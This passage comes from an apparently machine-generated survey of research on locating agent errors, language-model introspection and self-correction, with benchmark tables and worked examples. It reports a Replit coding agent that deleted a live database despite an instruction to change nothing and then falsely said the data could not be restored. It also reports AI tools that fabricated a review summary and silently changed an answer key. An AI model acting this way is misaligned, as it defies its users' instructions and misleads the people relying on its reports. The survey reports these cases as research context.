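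- At step 16, the assistant places *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten. The retrieved table has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. Leaving out *Demon Slayer*, which belongs in both rankings, makes the count one too low.
- At step 12, the browsing agent had retrieved a table with the needed entry in it, so there is nothing to correct.

Step 16 is therefore the decisive error, which matches the experts' label. Without the link to step 12, a judge could not tell whether the browsing agent had found an incomplete table or the assistant had misread a complete one.

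Deng and colleagues ran DeFA and seven other methods on Who&When, and on 300 text records from a successor, Who&When Pro, whose errors are deliberate insertions. The step accuracies with the model GLM-5.2 include these:

| | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
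| Binary search | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 67.9% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA also identified the exact step more often than the other methods with the two other models Deng and colleagues tried. Its advantage nearly disappeared when answers within three steps of the correct one were counted as right, and with one of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole record at once did slightly better on that measure. Tracing dependencies seems to help mainly in choosing among neighbouring steps.

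Bi and colleagues' AgentScope also turns the record into a graph. It describes each step's purpose, reasoning and action in a fixed format, then runs separate checks for ten types of failure, such as repeating earlier steps or taking an action that doesn't fit the stated plan. A judge then chooses the candidate whose consequences best explain the outcome. On AgentErrata, 303 records the same team made by planting failures in successful runs, AgentScope named the right step in 28–31% of cases with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A plain judge that read the whole record using the same models did so in 2–4%.

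That comparison favours AgentScope, because the team planted failures from the same list of ten types that its checks cover. On Who&When with GPT-5.1, when neither method was given the right answer, AgentScope tied with the step-by-step judge on short records (25.4% each) and scored slightly lower on long ones (22.4% against 24.1%).

The plain judge's scores are also hard to reconcile across datasets, so an accuracy figure for failure attribution means little without the dataset's name. Judges that read the whole record at once scored about 70% on Who&When Pro and at most 4% on AgentErrata, although both sets contain planted errors. The judges were different models, and Who&When Pro's scoring accepts more than one answer for some records. AgentErrata also includes failures such as loops and stopping too early, where the choice of which step is at fault may be a matter of convention.

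### Changing a step and running again

All these methods estimate whether changing a step would have prevented the failure by reading the record of the run. Another method is to change the suspected step, run the system again from that point and see whether it succeeds.

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses this to produce training data. In failed runs, it tries corrections to find the step whose repair leads to success. In successful runs, it inserts a fault. If the run then fails, the inserted fault is the decisive error, because the same run succeeded without it. This produced more than 2,000 records with a known decisive step, which *AgenTracer* used to train a fairly small model to locate errors in new records. The label for an inserted fault is certain, but the fault may not resemble the mistakes that agents make by themselves.

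*DoVer* (2025) diagnoses a failure by testing a proposed cause: it makes a targeted change to the run and checks what happens. For the billing agent, this would mean restoring the project to its state at step 8, supplying the correct exchange-rate rule and letting the agent finish.

Such a test needs a system that can save its state and restart from it, and DoVer reports that adding this to existing systems took considerable engineering work. Restoring a saved state also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. An agent that fails one time in three might succeed on the second attempt without any correction, so a fair test would also rerun the original step several times. A correction that gives away the answer could lead to success from almost any step, including one that didn't cause the failure.

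### Reading the judge's internal states

A model may compute information that its answer doesn't use. Zheng and colleagues had seven small open models read Who&When records, and collected their internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) at the end of each step. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to score each step from these numbers. The highest-scoring step was the right one in 37–48% of short records and 18–29% of long ones, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same models which step caused the failure, no prompt got above 24% on short records or 18% on long ones.

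Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between the models' knowledge and their answers. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the probe had learned from labelled records in the same benchmark and may have picked up regularities in the labels, such as which kinds of turn the experts tended to blame. Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They found attention heads (components that determine which earlier text the model draws on) that focused on the failing step, and used them to steer the heads that produce the answer. This raised the accuracy of one model's own answers on short records from at most 14% to 30%. They had used labels to choose the first group of heads, but the method needed no labels for new records.

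Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use internal states to deal with a problem they call downstream contamination. After an error, the later steps inherit its consequences and can look worse than the error did. For example, a wrong click may be inconspicuous, while the confused attempts to recover from it are obvious. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step a score for how unusual its internal representation is. It then uses the model's attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one, and passes some of the later steps' scores back:

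final score of a step = its own score + γ × the weighted average score of later steps that draw on it

The weights are the estimated dependencies, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the step at fault in 48% of short records and 34% of long ones. The three basic procedures, using the same model, found it in at most 17% and 16%. SOAP learns from failed runs that aren't labelled with the step at fault, although the researchers used some labelled records to choose its settings.

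### When a failure has several causes

Suppose the billing agent's function had used the wrong exchange rate and also miscalculated sales tax, so that correcting either mistake alone would have left the books unbalanced. If the same agent carries on after each correction and misses the other mistake, neither mistake is decisive, even though both contributed to the failure. Under Zhang and colleagues' more generous wording, the later actions would be correct too, so only the earlier mistake counts as decisive. Neither result is much use to someone repairing the program, who needs to know about both mistakes.

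People often disagree about causes even without such a puzzle. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 records, without being told what a correct run should look like. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. The paper attributes the disagreement to different ideas of a good strategy. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame an early decision to write code, whereas another may find that decision acceptable.

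They also argue that models scored poorly on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only one right answer. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and scored the ranking's agreement with the experts' ranking from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system's records, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter, automatically generated ones, where a random ranking scored 0.31. These results show that models find many of the steps that experts object to, but they don't show that a model could pick out the step whose correction would have saved the run, because a ranking can earn credit without identifying that step.

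How much the experts disagree probably also depends on what they are asked. Barke and colleagues report close agreement among three annotators on 30 records (a mean κ of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but those annotators shared a definition and a checklist. Experts asked to find every harmful step have more room to differ in how strict they are.

Barke and colleagues also chose a different target, the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In one Who&When record, the experts had blamed a step that the team of agents later recovered from by switching from its web browser to its file reader. The run became unrecoverable only afterwards, when an agent invented a file path. Bi and colleagues similarly found that many of the GPT-5.1 answers marked wrong named later points in the same chain of events as the labelled step. They distinguish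 between the point where a failure starts, the point where it first becomes visible, the point where recovery becomes impossible, and the step that commits the agent to a wrong result.

Looking for one decisive error is reasonable when deciding where to restart a run, since a restart needs one starting point. It is less suitable for preventing the next failure. In the billing case, the earliest decisive step is the faulty function, but routinely testing foreign currencies might catch more future errors than correcting that function. For prevention, a short list of suspect steps with reasons would probably be more useful, and the results for locating errors within three steps suggest that current models can already produce one.

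### Diagnosing one's own record

In most of this work, one model diagnoses a failure from another model's record. The short records in Who&When are a partial exception, because GPT-4o powered both the agents and the main judge. When the judge wasn't given the right answer to the task, it identified the step that caused the failure in 14–17% of cases, below the 19% expected from choosing at random. The judge was still a separate instance reading a transcript, and it was told from the start that the run had failed, which agents seldom notice about their own work. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that SOAP could read the internal states of the agent's own model, but their tests on Who&When used small open models to read the records of other systems.

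It is therefore unclear whether an agent would be better or worse than an outsider at finding the step that caused its failure. The agent might have information that never reached the record, but it might also still hold the false belief that caused the error. Whether its account of the error is true is a separate question.

Locating an error seems to help with correcting it. Tyen and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, found that models were poor at finding the mistake in a chain of reasoning but corrected it better when told its location. Part of the benefit may have come from learning that there was a mistake at all.

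Later results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of location. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, and accuracy on later tasks was 6–15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the faulty component of an automated workflow, classifies the cause and chooses a matching repair. The system repaired 71.3% of the failed workflows, more than any method it was compared with. Both systems supply the type of error as well as its location, and the second also screens its repairs before trying them. To test location alone, a study would have to compare how a model does when pointed to the right step and when pointed to a plausible wrong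 one.

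## Whether a system's explanation of its own mistake is true

Suppose someone shows the billing agent the wrong refund and asks why it used the current exchange rate. The agent might reply that it concentrated on the usual case and forgot that customers can pay in foreign currencies. This may be true, but a programmer who had never seen the agent could have given the same explanation, because forgetting an unusual case is a common cause of such mistakes. The agent may instead have considered foreign currencies and wrongly assumed that refunds use the current rate. Its explanation would then be false, and anyone who relied on it would fix the wrong thing.

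A language model is trained on many accounts of mistakes, so it can produce a plausible explanation for one of its own whether or not it has any information about that mistake. A saved reasoning trace narrows the possible explanations, but it is not a full record of what the model computed.

### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often do something similar. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

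Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on general theories of why people do things. In some of their experiments, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave about the same reasons as the people who had been in it. An explanation that an outsider could have given may still be correct, but it is not evidence that the person looked inward.

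*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies the same caution to language models. Introspection is access to one's own internal states that does not come from observing one's own behaviour. Singh and colleagues say a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using the model's input alone. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes a stricter criterion from Song and colleagues, under which the system must learn about its states by a route that is more reliable or uses fewer resources than a third party's observation. The billing agent would not meet this standard if another model could read its transcript and name the cause of the error just as often, using no more resources.

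In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state to count as introspective. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so meets only the first condition. Third, the state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it says so. Lindsey did not demonstrate this fourth condition directly.

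A model's explanation of its mistake is true only if the internal state it reports existed and caused the mistake. The billing agent could correctly report that it had represented foreign currencies internally and still be wrong about why it chose the current rate.

### Adding 36 and 59

A model can also give a false explanation of a correct answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model used several internal routes in parallel:

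- One route estimated the size of the sum and arrived at a number near 92.
- Another worked out the last digit. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum had to end in 5.
- Of the numbers that end in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, only 95 is close to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the model had not used it. The mismatch probably arose because nothing in training makes the model's description match its method. The model learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers were right, and it learned to describe addition from texts written for people.

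Such reports are sometimes accurate. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the addition with another problem the Anthropic researchers gave the same model, which was to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. The steps the model reported for this problem matched the ones it had computed internally. Both reports read like competent arithmetic, so a reader without access to the model's activations could not have told which was true.

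### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider can learn. The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". The researchers then gave it that prompt in a separate conversation. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

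Each model first went through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, here 30,000 questions about its own behaviour with the correct answers. Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of material that neither had seen in this training:

| Model whose answers were predicted | Correct predictions by the model itself | Correct predictions by the other model |
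|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability does not explain the result. More examples did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without teaching it anything new about itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions were therefore not based only on what it had learned about itself earlier.

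These results are good evidence of privileged access, but of a narrow kind. Even after fine-tuning, the models were wrong more often than right, and before it GPT-4o did little better than if it had always guessed the most common answer. The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Another test asked both models to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. This failure matters more for explaining mistakes than the success at predicting second letters, because giving way to a user's doubt is a real source of error.

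Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally computing the answer they would give and then identifying a property of it. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs. It would also reveal very little about what causes a model's answers. A model may be able to predict its answer without knowing why it would give it, just as a programmer can run a program and see what it prints without knowing why.

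*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* recounts that when Song and colleagues tested grammatical judgements, models predicted their own judgements no better than an outside model with equivalent knowledge did. This is a harder comparison than Binder and colleagues' because a similar outsider can use its own judgement to guess the other model's. Part of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore come from an advantage that a sufficiently similar model shares.

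### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey's main experiment changed a model's internal state in a known way and tested whether the model reported the change. To obtain a pattern for a concept such as dust, he recorded the model's activations when he asked it about dust, then subtracted its average activations for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a different prompt, in which he told it that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

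Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases in which the model infers the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer (one of the successive stages of computation in the model). It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

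Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found that they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. Still, most injections went undetected or unreported. In one failure, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but then wrote that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The success rate also depended on the prompt telling the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

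Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explaining a mistake. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the transcript. The second account was still false, because Lindsey had supplied the word, so an explanation that draws on internal states can be wrong about the cause.

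Singh and colleagues question what the detection experiment measures. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual only when there was an injection, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual, without knowing about its activations. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but there was no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often labelled these trials as injections too. When the models could also answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

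Outsiders cannot run this control on Claude because they have no access to its activations. Opus 4.1 also named the injected concept, which a general alarm alone could not explain. But injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it anyway, so once the alarm had led the model to answer yes, it could have given the right name without any further self-knowledge. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that the mechanism behind it may be shallow. His experiments also predate current models, and the results may not hold for them.

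### Reporting and steering activations

Li and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people watch a score computed from their brain activity and learn to influence it. The model reads short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral acts. For each sentence i, the researchers average the model's activations over the words to get h̄ᵢ, measure how far this average extends in a chosen direction w, and turn the result into a label:

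aᵢ = w · h̄ᵢ, and yᵢ = 1 if aᵢ is above the median, otherwise 0

The model then receives a series of labelled sentences, without being told what the labels mean, and has to label a new one. Li and colleagues found that models could do this for some directions, particularly those with a clear meaning and those along which the activations varied most. They concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their own activity.

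A model may also be able to predict the label from the sentence alone. If w separates moral from immoral acts, the model can label the sentence by judging the act, without any information about its own activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before computing w, which gave a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell to about the level expected from always choosing the more common label. For directions that Li and colleagues had chosen by how much the activations varied along them, a simple classifier given only the initial encoding of the words did at least as well as the models.

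Singh and colleagues found the same flaw in a test of whether models can identify when they are relying on memory and when on a text that contradicts it, which would help explain a factual error. Llama 3 70B put 46% of cases in the right one of three groups, while a classifier given only two of the names involved, such as France and Rome, got 50% right.

Li and colleagues also asked models to steer their activations towards a given label. A model that writes its own sentence can do this by writing about a moral or an immoral act, so Singh and colleagues take success as evidence only that models control what they write. This objection is weaker when the sentence is fixed. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activation pattern for that word was stronger when he told them to think about it than when he told them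 not to. This was true of all the models, including those that were poor at detecting injections, so steering an internal state seems easier than reporting one.

A model might also use information about itself that it can't put into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models can act on knowledge of their internal states, without relying on self-reports, as research on animals must. Leading models released since early 2024 do increasingly well on such tests, especially at using their own confidence. An agent can use its confidence to decide when to look for a mistake, but not to explain the mistake.

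### Reporting what drove a decision

Models' self-reports appear more accurate when they concern decisions. In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had language models and 436 people choose between homes that differed in six attributes. Many such choices show roughly how much weight each attribute carried. For example, someone who repeatedly accepts a longer commute to get a larger garden gives the garden more weight. The models and people then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people.

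This improvement came within about a year of model development, but it does not establish introspection. Homes are a familiar subject, so a model whose preferences match those of most buyers could report its weights accurately by describing a typical buyer.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) gave models unusual preferences that they could not guess from common sense. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed random weights, in 100 kinds of decision, without telling them the weights. One model might learn, for example, to give a lot of weight to a condo's ceiling height. The weights the models later reported correlated with the ones their choices revealed at r = 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so common sense does not explain the correlation. GPT-4o's reports account for about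 29% of the variation in its actual weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), which is well above zero but a poor basis for a detailed diagnosis.

Another possible shortcut is for a model to infer its weights from its earlier choices in the conversation, as an outsider could. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) prevents this by putting every choice and every report in a separate conversation. It also compares the reports with how the model actually chose, rather than with the preferences that training was supposed to produce. Otherwise, a model that had learned the intended preferences imperfectly could get credit for reciting them.

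Singh and colleagues point out that even accurate reports of this kind may come from a system's stored knowledge about itself, not from monitoring a decision as it happens. That knowledge could explain a habit, such as always neglecting foreign currencies, but would be less help in explaining a mistake that happened once.

A mistake is usually a single decision, and reports about single decisions are less dependable when the options are close. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the attribute a model names as the reason for a choice with the attribute that, according to a statistical model of its behaviour, drove the choice. In the quarter of choices with the smallest margins, the two differed 42.0% of the time. Some of these cases were near ties between attributes, where naming a single reason is somewhat arbitrary, but the two also differed in a substantial minority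 of cases with one clear driver.

### Six models explain the same error

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared models' explanations of an error with how often they made it. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers about happiness for a college biology exam. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was casual and about ice hockey. Six models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

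The table gives accuracy and mean confidence when the models had only the three answers. It also gives accuracy when the prompt added a hint that writers may adapt their style to their audience, and the number of explanations containing "stereotype" or a related word:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy with the hint | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 100% | 18 of 96 |
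| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 89% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 84% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 36% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 22% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 18% | 68 of 114 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, but it referred to stereotyping far more often than any other. Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible writing than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

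The results show that an insightful explanation is no sign of good judgement, but DeepSeek V4's self-criticism may well have been correct. The model attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials, as one would expect if it took formal writing as a sign of age. However, it had just learned the true ages, and anyone with the same information could have reached the same diagnosis. It also couldn't have applied the lesson in Lee's other sessions, because each one started without any memory of the rest.

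Reminding a model that a student may write formally for a teacher comes close to testing the stated cause of its errors. If the model errs because it fails to account for this, the hint should improve its accuracy. The hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 21 points but did not detectably change DeepSeek V4's. This does not refute DeepSeek V4's explanation, because a hint may be too weak to overcome a strong bias.

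The study is also very small, with three texts on one topic. It has no human participants for comparison and measures self-criticism by word count. Lee reports that the signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can recheck the ages against them.

### The deleted database

A case from July 2025 shows how an agent's account of a mistake can mix true, false and untestable claims. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. In exchanges that Lemkin published, the agent admitted running the command without permission and said it had panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

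The admission was true, and someone could have confirmed it without the agent's help, since the data was gone and the instruction was in the conversation. The claim about restoring the data was false, as a single attempt showed. A human programmer might also have blamed panic, but nobody could check whether anything in the model corresponded to it. Replit later began separating its agent's development databases from live ones. That change addresses a cause the agent's confession left out, that a mistaken command could reach live data.

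Lee's study produced smaller examples of unreliable accounts. The AI tools that helped with the analysis fabricated a summary of a code review and changed the answer key without mentioning it. Lee found both errors by checking the work by hand.

### Testing an explanation by removing the cause

An explanation can be checked if it implies what would have happened without the cause it names. Suppose the billing agent blames its mistake on a worked example in the specification, in which the customer paid in dollars. If that is right, an agent given the specification without that example should make the mistake less often. Deleting the example is a fair test because it gives the agent no information about the correct rate.

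The test needs repeated runs, as does replaying a run to find its decisive error. If the agent made the mistake in 14 of 20 runs with the original specification and in 4 of 20 with the example deleted, the explanation would have good support. Deleting an unrelated example should leave the figure near 14. If that deletion also lowered the figure to 4, the more likely cause would be the length of the specification or something else that both deletions changed.

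The same reasoning applies to causes inside a model if researchers can alter its activations. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, blocking the carried one would have given 85. If it used the parallel routes, disturbing the rough estimate should produce a number that still ends in 5 but may be far from 95. Both explanations make definite predictions, whereas "I panicked" does not.

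Passing this test would show that the agent's explanation was true, but not that it came from introspection. Researchers could test for introspection by giving a second model the same transcript, asking it to name a cause, and testing both explanations in the same way. The agent would have shown privileged access only if its explanations passed more often than the second model's. None of the experiments described here made this comparison for an agent's explanations of its own mistakes. For someone repairing the billing program, though, a correct explanation inferred from the transcript is just as useful as one that came from introspection.

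## Correcting a mistake and keeping the lesson

When someone shows the billing agent a wrong refund, the agent has evidence of an error to fix. More often, nobody knows whether there is an error, and a system reviews its work in case there is one. It may fix an error, but it may also break something that worked. Even a good fix helps only the current program. The agent can make the same mistake on its next job unless it is given some record of the lesson.

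### When a second look helps

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises its answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)f − a·s

and accuracy rises only if (1 − a)f is greater than a·s.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 first answers right (a = 0.8), and its revision fixes 20% of the wrong answers (f = 0.2) and spoils 6% of the right ones (s = 0.06). The revision fixes 40 answers and spoils 48, which leaves 792 right and lowers accuracy from 80% to 79.2%. Accuracy falls even though the model fixes wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If only half of the first answers had been right, the same rates would have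 raised accuracy from 50% to 57%.

The condition gets stricter as a model improves. It is equivalent to f/s > a/(1 − a), and Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the right-hand side is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

A model that is usually right can't meet this condition by changing answers at random. If each question has one right answer, changing a right answer always spoils it, while changing a wrong one may produce another wrong one. Suppose half of the changes to wrong answers succeed. At 80% accuracy, the model has to change its wrong answers at more than eight times the rate at which it changes its right ones. Useful revision therefore depends on monitoring, and a low s matters at least as much as a high f.

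If the first round of self-correction lowers accuracy, more rounds do not help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes a model that revises one answer repeatedly and sees only the latest version each time. If f is the chance that a round fixes a wrong answer and s is the chance that it spoils a right one, the probability that the answer is right approaches f/(f + s), whatever it was at the start. The rates in the example give 0.2/0.26, or about 77%, so accuracy would fall from 80% to 79.2%, then to 78.6%, and continue towards 77%. Real question sets mix easy and hard questions with different rates, so the formula is only approximate for a whole set.

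### Self-Refine and the reply to it

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and use that feedback to rewrite it. The loop ran for up to four rounds, and the prompt kept all the earlier drafts and feedback. With GPT-4, evaluators preferred the refined conversational reply about three times in four. The share of programs that GPT-4 made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its score for fitting a long list of required concepts into a sentence rose from 15% to 45%.

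On school maths problems, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to a failure to recognise errors. For 94% of its maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong. The gain was more than 5 points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, isolated what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without any external feedback. They asked models to answer, review the answer for problems, and answer again. Accuracy fell:

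| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule the model never changes a right answer, so even random guessing would raise accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

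Reitich used published totals to work out how often GPT-4 spoiled right answers and fixed wrong ones when revising its work. It got 191 of 200 maths problems right at first and 183 after one revision. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, the revision must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. When the procedure revised only the wrong answers, the total rose to 195, so GPT-4 fixed four of the nine. Its main problem was therefore spoiling right answers, though it also failed to fix most of the wrong ones.

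Huang and colleagues also argued that, because revision uses several model calls, a fair comparison should give a simpler method the same number. When several copies of a model debated the maths problems, they scored 83.0% using nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The researchers' other objection was that, in the task of fitting concepts into a sentence, Self-Refine's feedback prompt contained useful instructions that the initial prompt lacked. With a better initial prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after it.

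### Later evidence

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* and found that Self-Refine raised average accuracy on all six datasets where they tried it, by between 1 and 22 points. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing should give about 25%. The starting score was lower than that, which suggests that part of the gain came from something other than better reasoning, such as fixing answers that were in the wrong format.

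Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and counted fixed and spoiled answers separately. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It did so for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. One can calculate from the counts what share of its wrong answers each model had to fix to break even:

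| Model and test | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Fixes needed to break even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 8.6% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet it gained 25.5 points because so few of its first answers were right. Its initial score of 17.4% is far below what this model usually scores on school maths, so the second pass may have made up for poor conditions in the first. Olmo fixed fewer of its errors than the larger Llama did, but it did better overall because it changed almost no right answers to wrong ones.

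The wording of the request also matters. On BoolQ, Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least. Forceful instructions to switch answers led models to change more right answers to wrong ones, without correcting enough wrong answers to compensate.

A system could instead revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the saved records do not establish that every classifier was tested on questions outside its training data.

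### Which tasks gain

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, asks what kind of task benefits from revision. In it, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic problems, general reasoning puzzles, expert-level exam questions and word games, with no outside feedback. The table shows three of the models before and after revision:

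| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula | 75.6% → 93.6% | 78.6% → 92.7% | 97.0% → 100% |
| Reasoning puzzles, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
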